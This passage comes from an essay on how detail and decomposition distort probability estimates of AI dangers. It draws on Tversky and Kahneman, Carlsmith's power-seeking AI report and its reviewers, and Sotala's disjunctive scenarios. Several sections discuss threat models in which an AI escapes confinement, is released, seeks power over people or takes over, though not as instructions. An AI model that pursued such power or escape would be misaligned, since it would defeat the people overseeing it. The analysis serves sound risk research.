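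Tversky and Kahneman also considered an idea close to Dorst and Mandelkern's later theory of guessing, that people prefer the statement with the best balance of information and probability. They thought this preference might contribute to the error but couldn't fully explain it, because people also made the error in numerical estimates and bets. They chose their problems to provoke errors, so a figure like 91% doesn't show how often people make such errors in ordinary forecasting.

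### Unpacking a claim into its parts

Writers can also add detail by listing the ways in which something could happen. This joins the parts with "or", so if the list ends with "or in some other way", the claim covers exactly the same futures as before and its probability shouldn't change. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people's estimates do change, because they attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a claim H against its alternative A is

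s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that a description brings to mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cybercrime gets worse" has a support of 3 and "cybercrime does not get worse" has a support of 2. The judged probability is 3/5, or 60%. If mentioning phishing, ransomware and "any other kind" raises the support for the first claim to 4, the judged probability rises to 67%. If a writer instead unpacks the second claim, by listing better defences, arrests and so on, and raises its support to 3, the judged probability of worsening cybercrime falls to 50%.

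Judging one possibility at a time seems to be enough to inflate estimates of it, even when people can't take its mention as a hint that it matters, as they might with a listed cause. Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate what share of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. The digit gives no hint about families, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

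Unpacking a claim can also lower estimates of its probability if the example is untypical. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) tested 162 students in Britain and the United States. One item described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Other students were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all items, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an untypical one such as horses. Students who had only memorised a list containing the untypical example gave 55.0%, so the example had to be part of the claim to lower the estimate.

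The same researchers had earlier found that students rated death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" as less likely than death from a natural cause. They suggest that when people judge by resemblance, they average the support for the parts instead of adding it up, so a weak example makes the whole seem less likely. A threat model that opens with its strangest route may therefore make readers take the whole danger less seriously. "AI will make cybercrime worse, through hacked refrigerators or in some other way" covers everything level 1 covers but would probably persuade fewer people.

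### Branches left out and branches added

Most scenarios leave out far more routes than they include, and people are bad at allowing for this. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes their 1978 experiment on why cars fail to start. Students saw a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. One group's tree had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Other groups saw only three of the six, plus the same last branch. Everyone estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

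Students who saw a full tree of reasons a car might not start put 7.8 of every 100 failures under "all other problems". One shortened tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so students who saw it should have put 46.8 under that heading. They put only about 16 there and assigned the other 30 or so to the three causes still listed. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

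People shown a fault tree with causes missing may have trusted whoever drew it to include everything important, which would be reasonable if that person were a competent expert. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the tree's cover story was. They also tested whether people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to, and whether they failed to think of the missing causes. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to estimates made from fault trees, and that unclear categories sometimes made the problem worse.

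A scenario with a single storyline can make that storyline seem more probable than it is and make readers forget the alternatives, as a fault tree with only one branch can. A defender who reads only about criminals using AI-written malware may spend too much on that threat and too little on phone fraud.

Adding branches can lead people to overestimate the chances of many outcomes at once. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which people estimated the chances of different futures for Canada and Japan, then worked through scenarios that led to them. Imagining the details made many of the futures seem more likely, and the probabilities added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes seem to have been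 more willing to take each new scenario seriously, which helps with most forecasts but hurts when they consider many vivid scenarios together.

### Burdensome Details

In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky applied the conjunction experiments to writing about the future. He thought that learning to spot the error in a side-by-side comparison was only a partial fix, because the forecasters in Istanbul were never shown such a comparison. He thought they needed to be alarmed by the word "and" in a single statement, and to consider other reasons why relations might be suspended.

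He measures the "absurdity" of each part of a claim in bits, the same unit he uses for the claim's content, and adds these up. One of his examples is a prediction that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments. If the support for mothers has an absurdity of 4 bits (a 1 in 16 chance) and the cuts have 1 bit (a 1 in 2 chance), the whole claim has 5 bits (a 1 in 32 chance). In a 1981 experiment, 68% of people ranked the two policies together as more likely than the support for mothers alone, apparently because the believable cuts made up for the unbelievable support.

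The sum is correct only if the second number measures how absurd the cuts are given that Reagan supports the mothers. If he would agree to that support only in exchange for cuts, the cuts add almost nothing and the total stays near 4 bits. Someone who penalizes every detail separately will make the mistake Marcus made with *AI 2027* and treat connected events as if they were independent.

Yudkowsky is more persuasive when he tells readers to ask how the writer knows each detail of a story. He imagines a futurist who describes China refusing to join an arms-control agreement on nanotechnology, and asks how anyone could know that it will be China. Evidence that an arms race is likely would not show which country will refuse. A writer can present good evidence for one part of a story and let it seem to support the rest.

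He also advises readers to feel every detail as a burden, and quotes a maxim that anyone who can lighten their burden must do so. Taken literally, the maxim leads to Popper's forecaster, who stays safe by saying nothing. It makes more sense to drop only the details that could not change a decision. The attacker's nationality will often be one of them.

People who write detailed stories can reply that they don't mean every detail literally. Someone who reads *Frankenstein* as a warning about reckless experiments doesn't expect a doctor to build that particular monster. This is a good defence only if readers know which details are illustrative.

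### Stories with a victim

Vivid detail can change how people feel about a risk without changing what they know about it. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI danger, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the size of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI before and after reading.

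Every story raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more. Participants found these stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that the vividness accounted for the difference. The story that raised concern the most was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only one that described a hypothetical future event rather than something from a news report.

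The study measured concern, not estimates of probability. A person may reasonably feel more for one victim than for a table of figures and still know which problem is larger. But vividness seems to affect estimates too. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often Americans died of 41 causes. They thought homicides killed about as many people as strokes, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. In general, they overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from quiet ones. A story about a nerve agent will probably have a similar effect on a reader who must then divide a budget between chemical weapons and less dramatic harms such as fraud.

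Scientists who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, had a similar experience in the 1970s. Leading researchers told the public about the remote risk of dangerous new organisms, and at first people praised them for it. They had been open about the uncertainty, but according to a later account quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists soon regretted speaking out.

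### Readers of AI 2027

The title and dated chapters of *AI 2027* led some readers to take its timeline as a firm prediction. More than seven months after publication, the writers noted that 2027 was only their most likely single year.

Even the most likely year for an event can have a low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives human-level AI a 12% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less than 10% in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 82% chance that AI will arrive in some other year, and the median is 2029. A story has to put the event on one date, so it can't show how likely the other dates are.

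On the original page, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess and "one of many possible futures". But a reader who remembered the title and the stated goal of predictive accuracy could be partly excused for misunderstanding. A general disclaimer seems to do little to counter a date in every heading, and printing a median next to the title would probably have worked better.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, which is a good reason to include so much detail. They added that it can make people realise a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. The experiments are a reason to be cautious about that second benefit, because imagining a future in detail tends to make it seem more likely even if the writer has learned nothing.

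Their method may have strengthened this effect. They wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending, and then threw the draft away and started again. Each period can follow naturally from the one before even when the whole story is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who use scenarios to estimate probabilities favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. The writers had some protection because they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, got comments from more than 100 people, and wrote a second ending.

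### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, an AI scenario may have moved the stock market. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. According to Lichtenberg (2026), it depicted a world in which AI had displaced so many office workers that unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index had fallen by 38%. The essay came out over a weekend, and the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points on Monday, 23 February.

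DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the essay the primary reason for the selling, although it clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Others were more careful. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay had "seemingly sparked" the volatility, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs, and agreed that those efforts had also hurt shares.

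The best evidence that the essay affected the market is the drop in shares of companies it named. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reported that many of them had fallen sharply, with the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each losing more than 9%. A general warning that AI threatens software companies would not have identified particular shares to sell. But fears about AI had already hit several industries that month, and Citrini may have named companies that investors were already worried about. IBM fell 13%, possibly for another reason. It is reasonable to conclude that the essay contributed to the fall, but the size of its effect is unknown.

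Even if the story caused the whole fall, investors didn't necessarily believe it. The Dow lost less than 2% that day. If investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash by just five percentage points, that would justify a fall of about 1.9% (0.05 × 38). Raising it that much could have been an overreaction, or a sensible response to a danger they had neglected. Some people may have sold only because they expected others to. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, but people who sold on Monday didn't have it when they made their decision.

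### Countermeasures

Support theory predicts that people will judge a story less probable when its alternatives are described in more detail, and Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed this for short descriptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But Tetlock's exercises show that both stories can come to seem likely, so a writer should judge them side by side, as shares of the same total probability. The rival also needs to be about as detailed as the original, or the comparison will favour whichever has the better plot.

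Asking for the coarse probability first helps less than one might expect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and then what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Even in that order, 65% of the students gave a higher answer to the second question. Two further changes to the questions helped much more.

| Form of the question | Share making the error |
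|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, also asking how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, also asking how many were over 55 | 11% |

A writer could apply the same format to the cybercrime claim by imagining 100 possible futures and asking in how many of them reported losses double by 2028, in how many AI enables more criminal groups to attack, and in how many both happen. These results come from students without statistical training and from a problem about men in a survey, who are easier to count than futures. The same researchers' best-known problem asks whether an outspoken woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and more than half of people still made the error when the researchers explained the logic or offered a bet.

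Asking for the coarse probability first also prevents the story from influencing it. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes anchoring, in which people start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Someone who reads the scenario first may use its probability, or its date, as that starting point. But a reader who begins with 80% for level 1 may also anchor on that figure and not go low enough for level 4, even if they rank the levels correctly.

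**Listing an "all other causes" branch.** The shortened fault trees had this branch, and people still assigned it only about a third of the failures they should have. Adding the label is not enough, and the writer also has to spend time thinking of what belongs there, preferably with help from people who haven't read the scenario. Past cases can also help the writer judge how large the branch should be. If a third of earlier incidents happened in ways nobody had listed beforehand, 5% is probably too small.

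**Forcing probabilities to add up to 100%** corrects the kind of excess that Tetlock found, but it doesn't show which numbers are wrong. The fault-tree estimates had to add up to 100 and were still badly distributed. Suppose a writer gives four routes 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, and "all other causes" 20%, for a total of 150%. Dividing everything by 1.5 brings the total to 100% but cuts the last branch to 13%, and people already tend to make that branch too small. It is better to settle the 20% first and shrink only the named routes, to about 25%, 22%, 18% and 15%.

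## Estimating an outcome from its steps and its paths

A writer who lists several routes to a harm, plus a branch for all other causes, still needs a probability for each. The usual method is to break each route into steps, multiply the probabilities of the steps, and add up the results. The estimate tends to come out too low if the multiplication is careless and too high if the addition is.

### The two formulas

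Suppose that a path to some harm has three steps, A, B and C, all of which must happen. The probability of the path is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In a longer chain, each new factor is the probability of a step given all the steps before it. Six steps at 50% each give 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, about 17 times higher, but the path is still much less likely than not.

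If two paths lead to the same outcome, the probability of the outcome is

P(path 1) + P(path 2) − P(both paths)

Subtracting the last term avoids double-counting the futures in which both paths occur. With many paths, it is easier to work out the chance that none happens and subtract it from 1. If ten independent paths have a 5% chance each, the chance that none happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the outcome has about a 40% chance. Adding the ten chances gives 50%, which would be right only if no two paths could happen together. If all ten always happened together, the answer would be 5%.

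An outcome can therefore be fairly likely even if every detailed story about it is unlikely. Proving one of the ten paths impossible lowers the total only from 40% to 37%. For the same reason, Marcus's objection to the exact story in *AI 2027* is weak evidence about the chance of an AI disaster by another route.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the first formula to the danger that humans lose control of AI. He estimated the chance that this would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. His argument is about "APS" systems, which are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. The probability he gives each premise assumes that all the earlier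 premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
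| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The right-hand column also gives the probabilities of some coarser outcomes. Someone planning for large disasters might care most about the 14% chance of trillion-dollar damage, which is nearly three times the final figure. Carlsmith compares that much damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas and thinks humanity might well recover control afterwards, so he gives the fifth premise only 40%.

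Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. His result ranged from about 1% to about 40% depending on whether he used low or high estimates for every premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

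In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. His note gave no new numbers for the six premises, so readers could not tell which step he had changed his mind about. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other numbers gives 9.9%. That is a natural change to consider given the AI Futures Project's November forecasts.

### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews, which Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects. The overall probabilities in the 12 public reviews ran from 0.00002% to at least 77%, with a median of about 3%. Six of the reviewers gave these answers:

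| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

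Moderate disagreements about individual premises can multiply into a huge disagreement about the outcome. Aschenbrenner and Lifland never differ by more than a factor of four on a single premise, but Lifland's overall figure is almost 60 times higher. Thorstad's very low figure comes mainly from two premises, the difficulty of building safe systems and the scale of the eventual loss of power. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40% for each, his result would be about 0.7%. A debate with Thorstad should start with those two premises rather than with feasibility, since he thought APS systems more likely to be feasible than Carlsmith did.

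The table also shows how much a change to one step affects the overall estimate. In his review, Aschenbrenner gave a 25% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. By the time he wrote *Situational Awareness*, he expected such systems much sooner. Raising that probability to 100% and leaving the others alone would raise his overall estimate from 0.5% to about 2%, though he may well have changed his other answers too.

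### The multiple stage fallacy

Two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, worried that dividing the argument into so many premises lowered the estimate. Yudkowsky had already named this problem the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone divides an event into stages, gives each stage a probability and multiplies the probabilities. The small result looks rigorous because it seems to respect the conjunction rule.

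His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The Alignment Forum page *multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive, from "free-for-all" to "endgame". An extract in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) shows that Silver got 2% by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage.

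By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination. His win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, because improbable events happen all the time, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence of a mistake, although the markets were also reacting to other news since August.

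Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake is to multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages. Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would have a 90% chance at every stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would have only a 40% chance at every stage. Considered alone, each stage has a 50% chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), as Silver assumed. But the chance of passing all six is

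0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 11%

Each success is evidence that Trump is a strong candidate, so his chance of passing the next stage rises from 50% at the first to 87% at the sixth. After four successes, he has a 72% chance of passing the last two, which is close to the markets' estimate. Silver later said, as quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been reasonable.

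Dependence matters just as much in models of AI risk. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy it, people ban the dangerous research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Suppose instead that each has an 80% chance in half of possible worlds and only a 20% chance in the other half, perhaps because of a race between countries. Each still works half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail rises to 21%.

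Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities, particularly if they have read a lot about overconfidence. If six steps really have a 95% chance each, the path has a 74% chance, but someone who won't go above 80% for any step will get 26%. A sceptic who wants a low number can therefore get one by adding steps. A commenter on the reviews of Carlsmith's report noted that even with a limit of 99%, ten trivial extra conditions would take almost a tenth off the estimate.

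One way to check for this is to split a step in two and see whether the product stays the same. If Carlsmith split his fifth premise, which he gives a 40% chance, into two equally likely steps, he should give each about 63%. Giving each 50% instead would lower the estimate from 40% to 25% with no new information about AI.

The remaining mistake is to treat a step as necessary when there are other ways to reach the next stage. Yudkowsky didn't think this much affected Silver's estimate, but it is why Carlsmith called his own result a lower bound.

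The same habits can also exaggerate a danger. Soares thought that survival, rather than disaster, required many things to go right. If humanity must pass six tests to survive and somebody gives each a 50% chance, the probability of disaster is more than 98%. If disaster instead requires six steps at 50% each, its probability is 1.6%. People who answer "about half" to every question can get either result, depending on how the writer set up the problem.

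### In defence of decomposition

Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had explained this in a footnote. He saw only one main route to revival, and the alternatives people suggested seemed to him far less likely. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had set a threshold beforehand and would have signed up for cryonics if his estimate had passed it.

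Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and then fully take them into account. A commenter on Yudkowsky's piece gave an example. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make many of the later failures less likely. With roughly 30 steps, it is hard to revise every later number for every such possibility. Kaufman also admitted that the many categories labelled "other" in his first version together had a 75% chance of causing failure.

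He still thought the method was a good one, because it makes people think through each step. Businesses routinely use it to estimate what share of potential customers will buy something, and he believes they do much better this way than by guessing the overall share. But businesses have the advantage of being able to measure how many customers pass each step, and no comparable data exist for civilisations building APS systems. Kaufman was right, though, that two disputed examples couldn't show whether the method usually helps or harms. One commenter remembered top forecasters in a large forecasting project using it all the time, but neither side offered a systematic comparison.

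Carlsmith also points out that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. A direct estimate of a catastrophe's probability can hide how many things must happen first. Some outcomes require many steps, and they don't become more likely when an estimate leaves those steps out.

The best reason to break an estimate into steps is that other people can then inspect it. If Aschenbrenner had said only "0.5%" and Lifland only "30%", neither could have learned much from the other. Their estimates for each step show that they disagreed about timing, the difficulty of building safe systems, and how well the world would respond to a serious failure. Yudkowsky recommends never using this style of reasoning, but readers can find and correct the errors he describes only when the steps are visible.

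### Sotala's many paths

Critics have said that arguments about AI danger depend on a long series of events all happening. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) replied that there are several pathways to danger, each of which could be enough by itself, so people who want to control AI have to deal with all of them.

He developed this in a chapter called "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk". According to Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, most discussion had assumed one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He offers alternatives to each step:

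- **Superintelligence.** An AI might need only a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people.
- **Escape.** Its owners might release it to make money, to commit crimes, for ethical reasons, or because they wrongly trust it. It could also remain officially confined while a company follows all its advice.
- **Takeover.** An AI that expects a rival to act first might attack early, with a poor chance of success, and kill millions of people before anyone stops it.

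These alternatives change how the probability of each step is calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 30% chance of escaping and that, if it doesn't escape, there is a 50% chance that somebody releases it. The chance that it gets free is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. A chain that includes only escape would give 30%, less than half the correct figure.

The third alternative also changes the outcome being estimated. Sotala includes catastrophes that kill ten million people or more, as well as complete takeovers. That is sensible, since both are worth preventing, but it means the total probability of all his paths can't be used to estimate Carlsmith's narrower outcome.

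A more serious weakness is that the paths share premises. The 2016 post starts its list with "Suppose that we built a general AI", so if nobody builds one, every path on the list fails. Suppose ten paths have a 5% chance each and all require a premise with a 10% chance. If the premise is true, each path has a 50% chance and at least one is almost certain to happen. The overall probability is therefore about 10%, compared with 40% for independent paths. The best method is to estimate the probability of the shared premise separately and multiply it by the chance of at least one path given that premise.

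A critic who rejects the premise shared by all the paths can remove nearly all the probability, even if rejecting any single path would remove little. Sotala partly answers this objection by including dangerous abilities that could appear in AI well short of superintelligence. Doubt that anyone will build general AI is also much weaker in 2026 than it was when he wrote the chapter. But most of his paths still require an AI that acts against people's interests, and many people who reject one of them for that reason will reject the others too.

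Lists of paths can also grow without any new evidence. Sotala's summary table lists two levels of advantage an AI might gain, nine sources of dangerous ability, nine ways of getting free, and either one AI or several. That makes 2 × 9 × 9 × 2, or 324 combinations, even ignoring the point at which the AI turns against humanity. Separating "criminal" from "terrorist" reasons for releasing an AI would add 36 more.

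Sotala attaches no probabilities to these combinations, and it would be unwise to start an estimate from them. If the combinations were mutually exclusive, giving each a 0.1% chance would produce a total of 32%, and 0.2% would produce 65%, yet nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% story from a 0.2% one. At 0.5% the total would be 162%, which is obviously impossible. Someone who wants to raise the alarm can add paths until a danger looks certain, just as a sceptic can add steps until it looks negligible. When a new path is only a subdivision of one already listed, its probability should be taken out of the existing path's, so that the total stays the same.

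### Comparing the whole with the parts

Several people who estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises had a view of the overall probability that didn't match the product of their estimates. Garfinkel's estimates multiply to 0.4%, but he was surprised by how low this was and would have predicted a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters about the premises. Their final median forecasts for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median forecast for all six being true was 1%.

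In all three cases the direct estimate was higher. Other routes to catastrophe can't explain the gap between the superforecasters' two figures, because both describe futures in which all six premises hold. The superforecasters may have given middling answers to the separate premises, or they may have judged the overall story more likely than it was.

Part of the gap could also come from combining medians. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. The first person gives 10% and 90%, the second gives 20% and 20%, and the third gives 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the products for the three people are 9%, 4% and 9%, and their median is 9%. A group's product of medians and median of products can therefore differ by more than a factor of two even if everyone is consistent.

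Since either kind of estimate can be wrong, a writer should make both:

1. Estimate the probability of the whole outcome and write it down before working on the parts.
2. List the main paths and a branch for everything else. Multiply conditional probabilities along each path, estimate any shared premise separately, and correct for overlap.
3. Compare the two results.
4. Look for the cause of any large gap, and change whichever estimate has the weaker reasons behind it.

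Suppose a writer gives a 45% chance that reported cybercrime losses in 2028 will be at least double those of 2025. The writer then estimates the chance of each path to that outcome. There is a 60% chance that AI greatly lowers the skill an attack needs. If it does, there is a 60% chance that many more groups attack, and if they do, there is a 30% chance that this alone doubles losses. That path has an 11% chance overall. Ordinary fraud has a 20% chance of doubling losses without help from AI, and everything else has a 5% chance. If these paths are independent, the chance that at least one of them doubles losses is 32%.

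The 13-point gap could mean that the first guess was too high or that the list omits a path. Here the list does omit one, in which AI and ordinary fraud each raise losses by half and so double them together. If the writer gives that path a 10% chance, the total rises to 42%, close to the original 45%. Such paths are easy to miss whenever several causes can add to the same quantity.

The writer shouldn't adjust the steps merely to reproduce the first guess, because then the second estimate provides no check. Each change needs a reason that would still be good if the change widened the gap between the two estimates. If a large gap remains, publishing both figures is better than publishing their average, since a reader may be able to find the mistake.

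## Choosing between a general claim, one story and several

A writer who has estimated how likely a danger is can describe it with a general claim about how things will end, one detailed story, or sketches of several different futures. A general claim may be enough to show that the danger deserves attention, but it rarely helps anyone choose between defences. One detailed story is better for finding faults in a policy, while several sketches are better for checking whether a plan would still work if something unexpected happened.

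### Easy and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the steps leading to it are not. An amateur playing chess against a far stronger opponent can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict any of the moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be in the same position against a superintelligent AI with goals of its own. If they are right, a critic who refutes one story about how the AI would win has ruled out only one of the ways it could win.

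The chess prediction is safe because it rests on a measured gap in skill. Chess federations rate players by their results, and in the standard formula the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference in ratings and a draw counts as half a point. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player can expect about 0.09 points per game. At 1,200 points, roughly the gap between a decent club player and the world champion, the figure is 0.001. The rules are fixed, both players start with the same pieces, and there are millions of past games to learn from.

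Nobody has a record like that for contests between humanity and a superintelligent AI. The two sides wouldn't start with equal pieces either, since people control the power stations, chip factories and armies. The AI would be more like a chess champion playing without a queen. A skilled enough player can still win that way, but nobody knows how much skill would make up for not having an army. Still, it is reasonable to infer from the analogy that an AI much better than people at research, persuasion and hacking, and determined to defeat them, would probably win.

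The chess analogy assumes an opponent, but people disagree about whether AI will become one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI, a 40% chance that its goals then conflict with human survival, a 70% chance that it gets enough freedom to act on them, and a 95% chance that it then wins. The overall chance of disaster is about 19%. Lowering the last figure to 80% reduces the total to 16%, while doubling the 40% raises it to 37%. The chess analogy supports the last step, which is the least disputed of the four.

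Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that today's training methods don't let developers choose an AI's goals, and that very few of the goals it might end up with would leave room for people. If both claims are right, the conflict is an easy call too. But informed people tend to agree about easy calls, and they disagree about this one. No chess expert would give the club player a 30% chance, whereas the reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed enormously about the chance of catastrophe. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is very worried, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) only that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

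### What a general claim can guide

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) object that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in vague, *a priori* terms. They think such accounts show that a catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how an AI with bad goals would cause large-scale damage. A reader who doesn't expect AI to improve abruptly could conclude that it is fine to wait for clearer signs of danger.

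They describe a more concrete danger, in which states build autonomous cyber weapons and lose control of them, possibly long before anyone builds superintelligence. They want governments to keep such weapons away from rogue actors, research defences against hostile AI, and provide essential services with backups that work without computers.

Dubber and Lazar's objection is only partly right. The general claim does recommend that people not build superintelligent AI until they know how to make it safe, which is more drastic than anything Dubber and Lazar propose. Waiting would also be a poor response to a claim that the first clear sign may come too late. But most people can't stop anyone from building superintelligence. A water company that hears only that AI may kill everyone, for example, still doesn't know what equipment to buy.

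Not all of Dubber and Lazar's recommendations depend on the particular route they describe. Backups that work without computers would also help against criminals and ordinary software failures. But trying to stop these weapons from spreading would make little sense if no state were going to build them, so that recommendation does depend on the route.

As noted earlier, Sam Clarke distinguishes between general and specific arguments. His example of a general argument is that AI could plausibly transform the world this century, and that shaping it would then be one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. A specific argument adds a particular kind of catastrophe. Clarke thinks the general argument is stronger and should come first when the audience isn't yet convinced. He also thinks that relying on the general argument would favour funding a wider range of work.

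One reply to Clarke was that arguing from a general claim can become a bait and switch. Someone who accepts that AI will matter enormously might conclude that armies shouldn't use it. The argument they accepted gives them no reason to work on training AI with human feedback, which the person who convinced them may then ask them to do. The same critic compared "people are probably damaging the climate" with "greenhouse gases are warming the planet", and only the second is a reason to cut emissions.

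Clarke agreed that people should work on the problem that convinced them, and suggested keeping the reasons to care separate from advice on what to do. That seems right, but it means a writer who starts with a general claim needs a second, more specific argument before recommending a particular measure.

### Why few people write detailed stories

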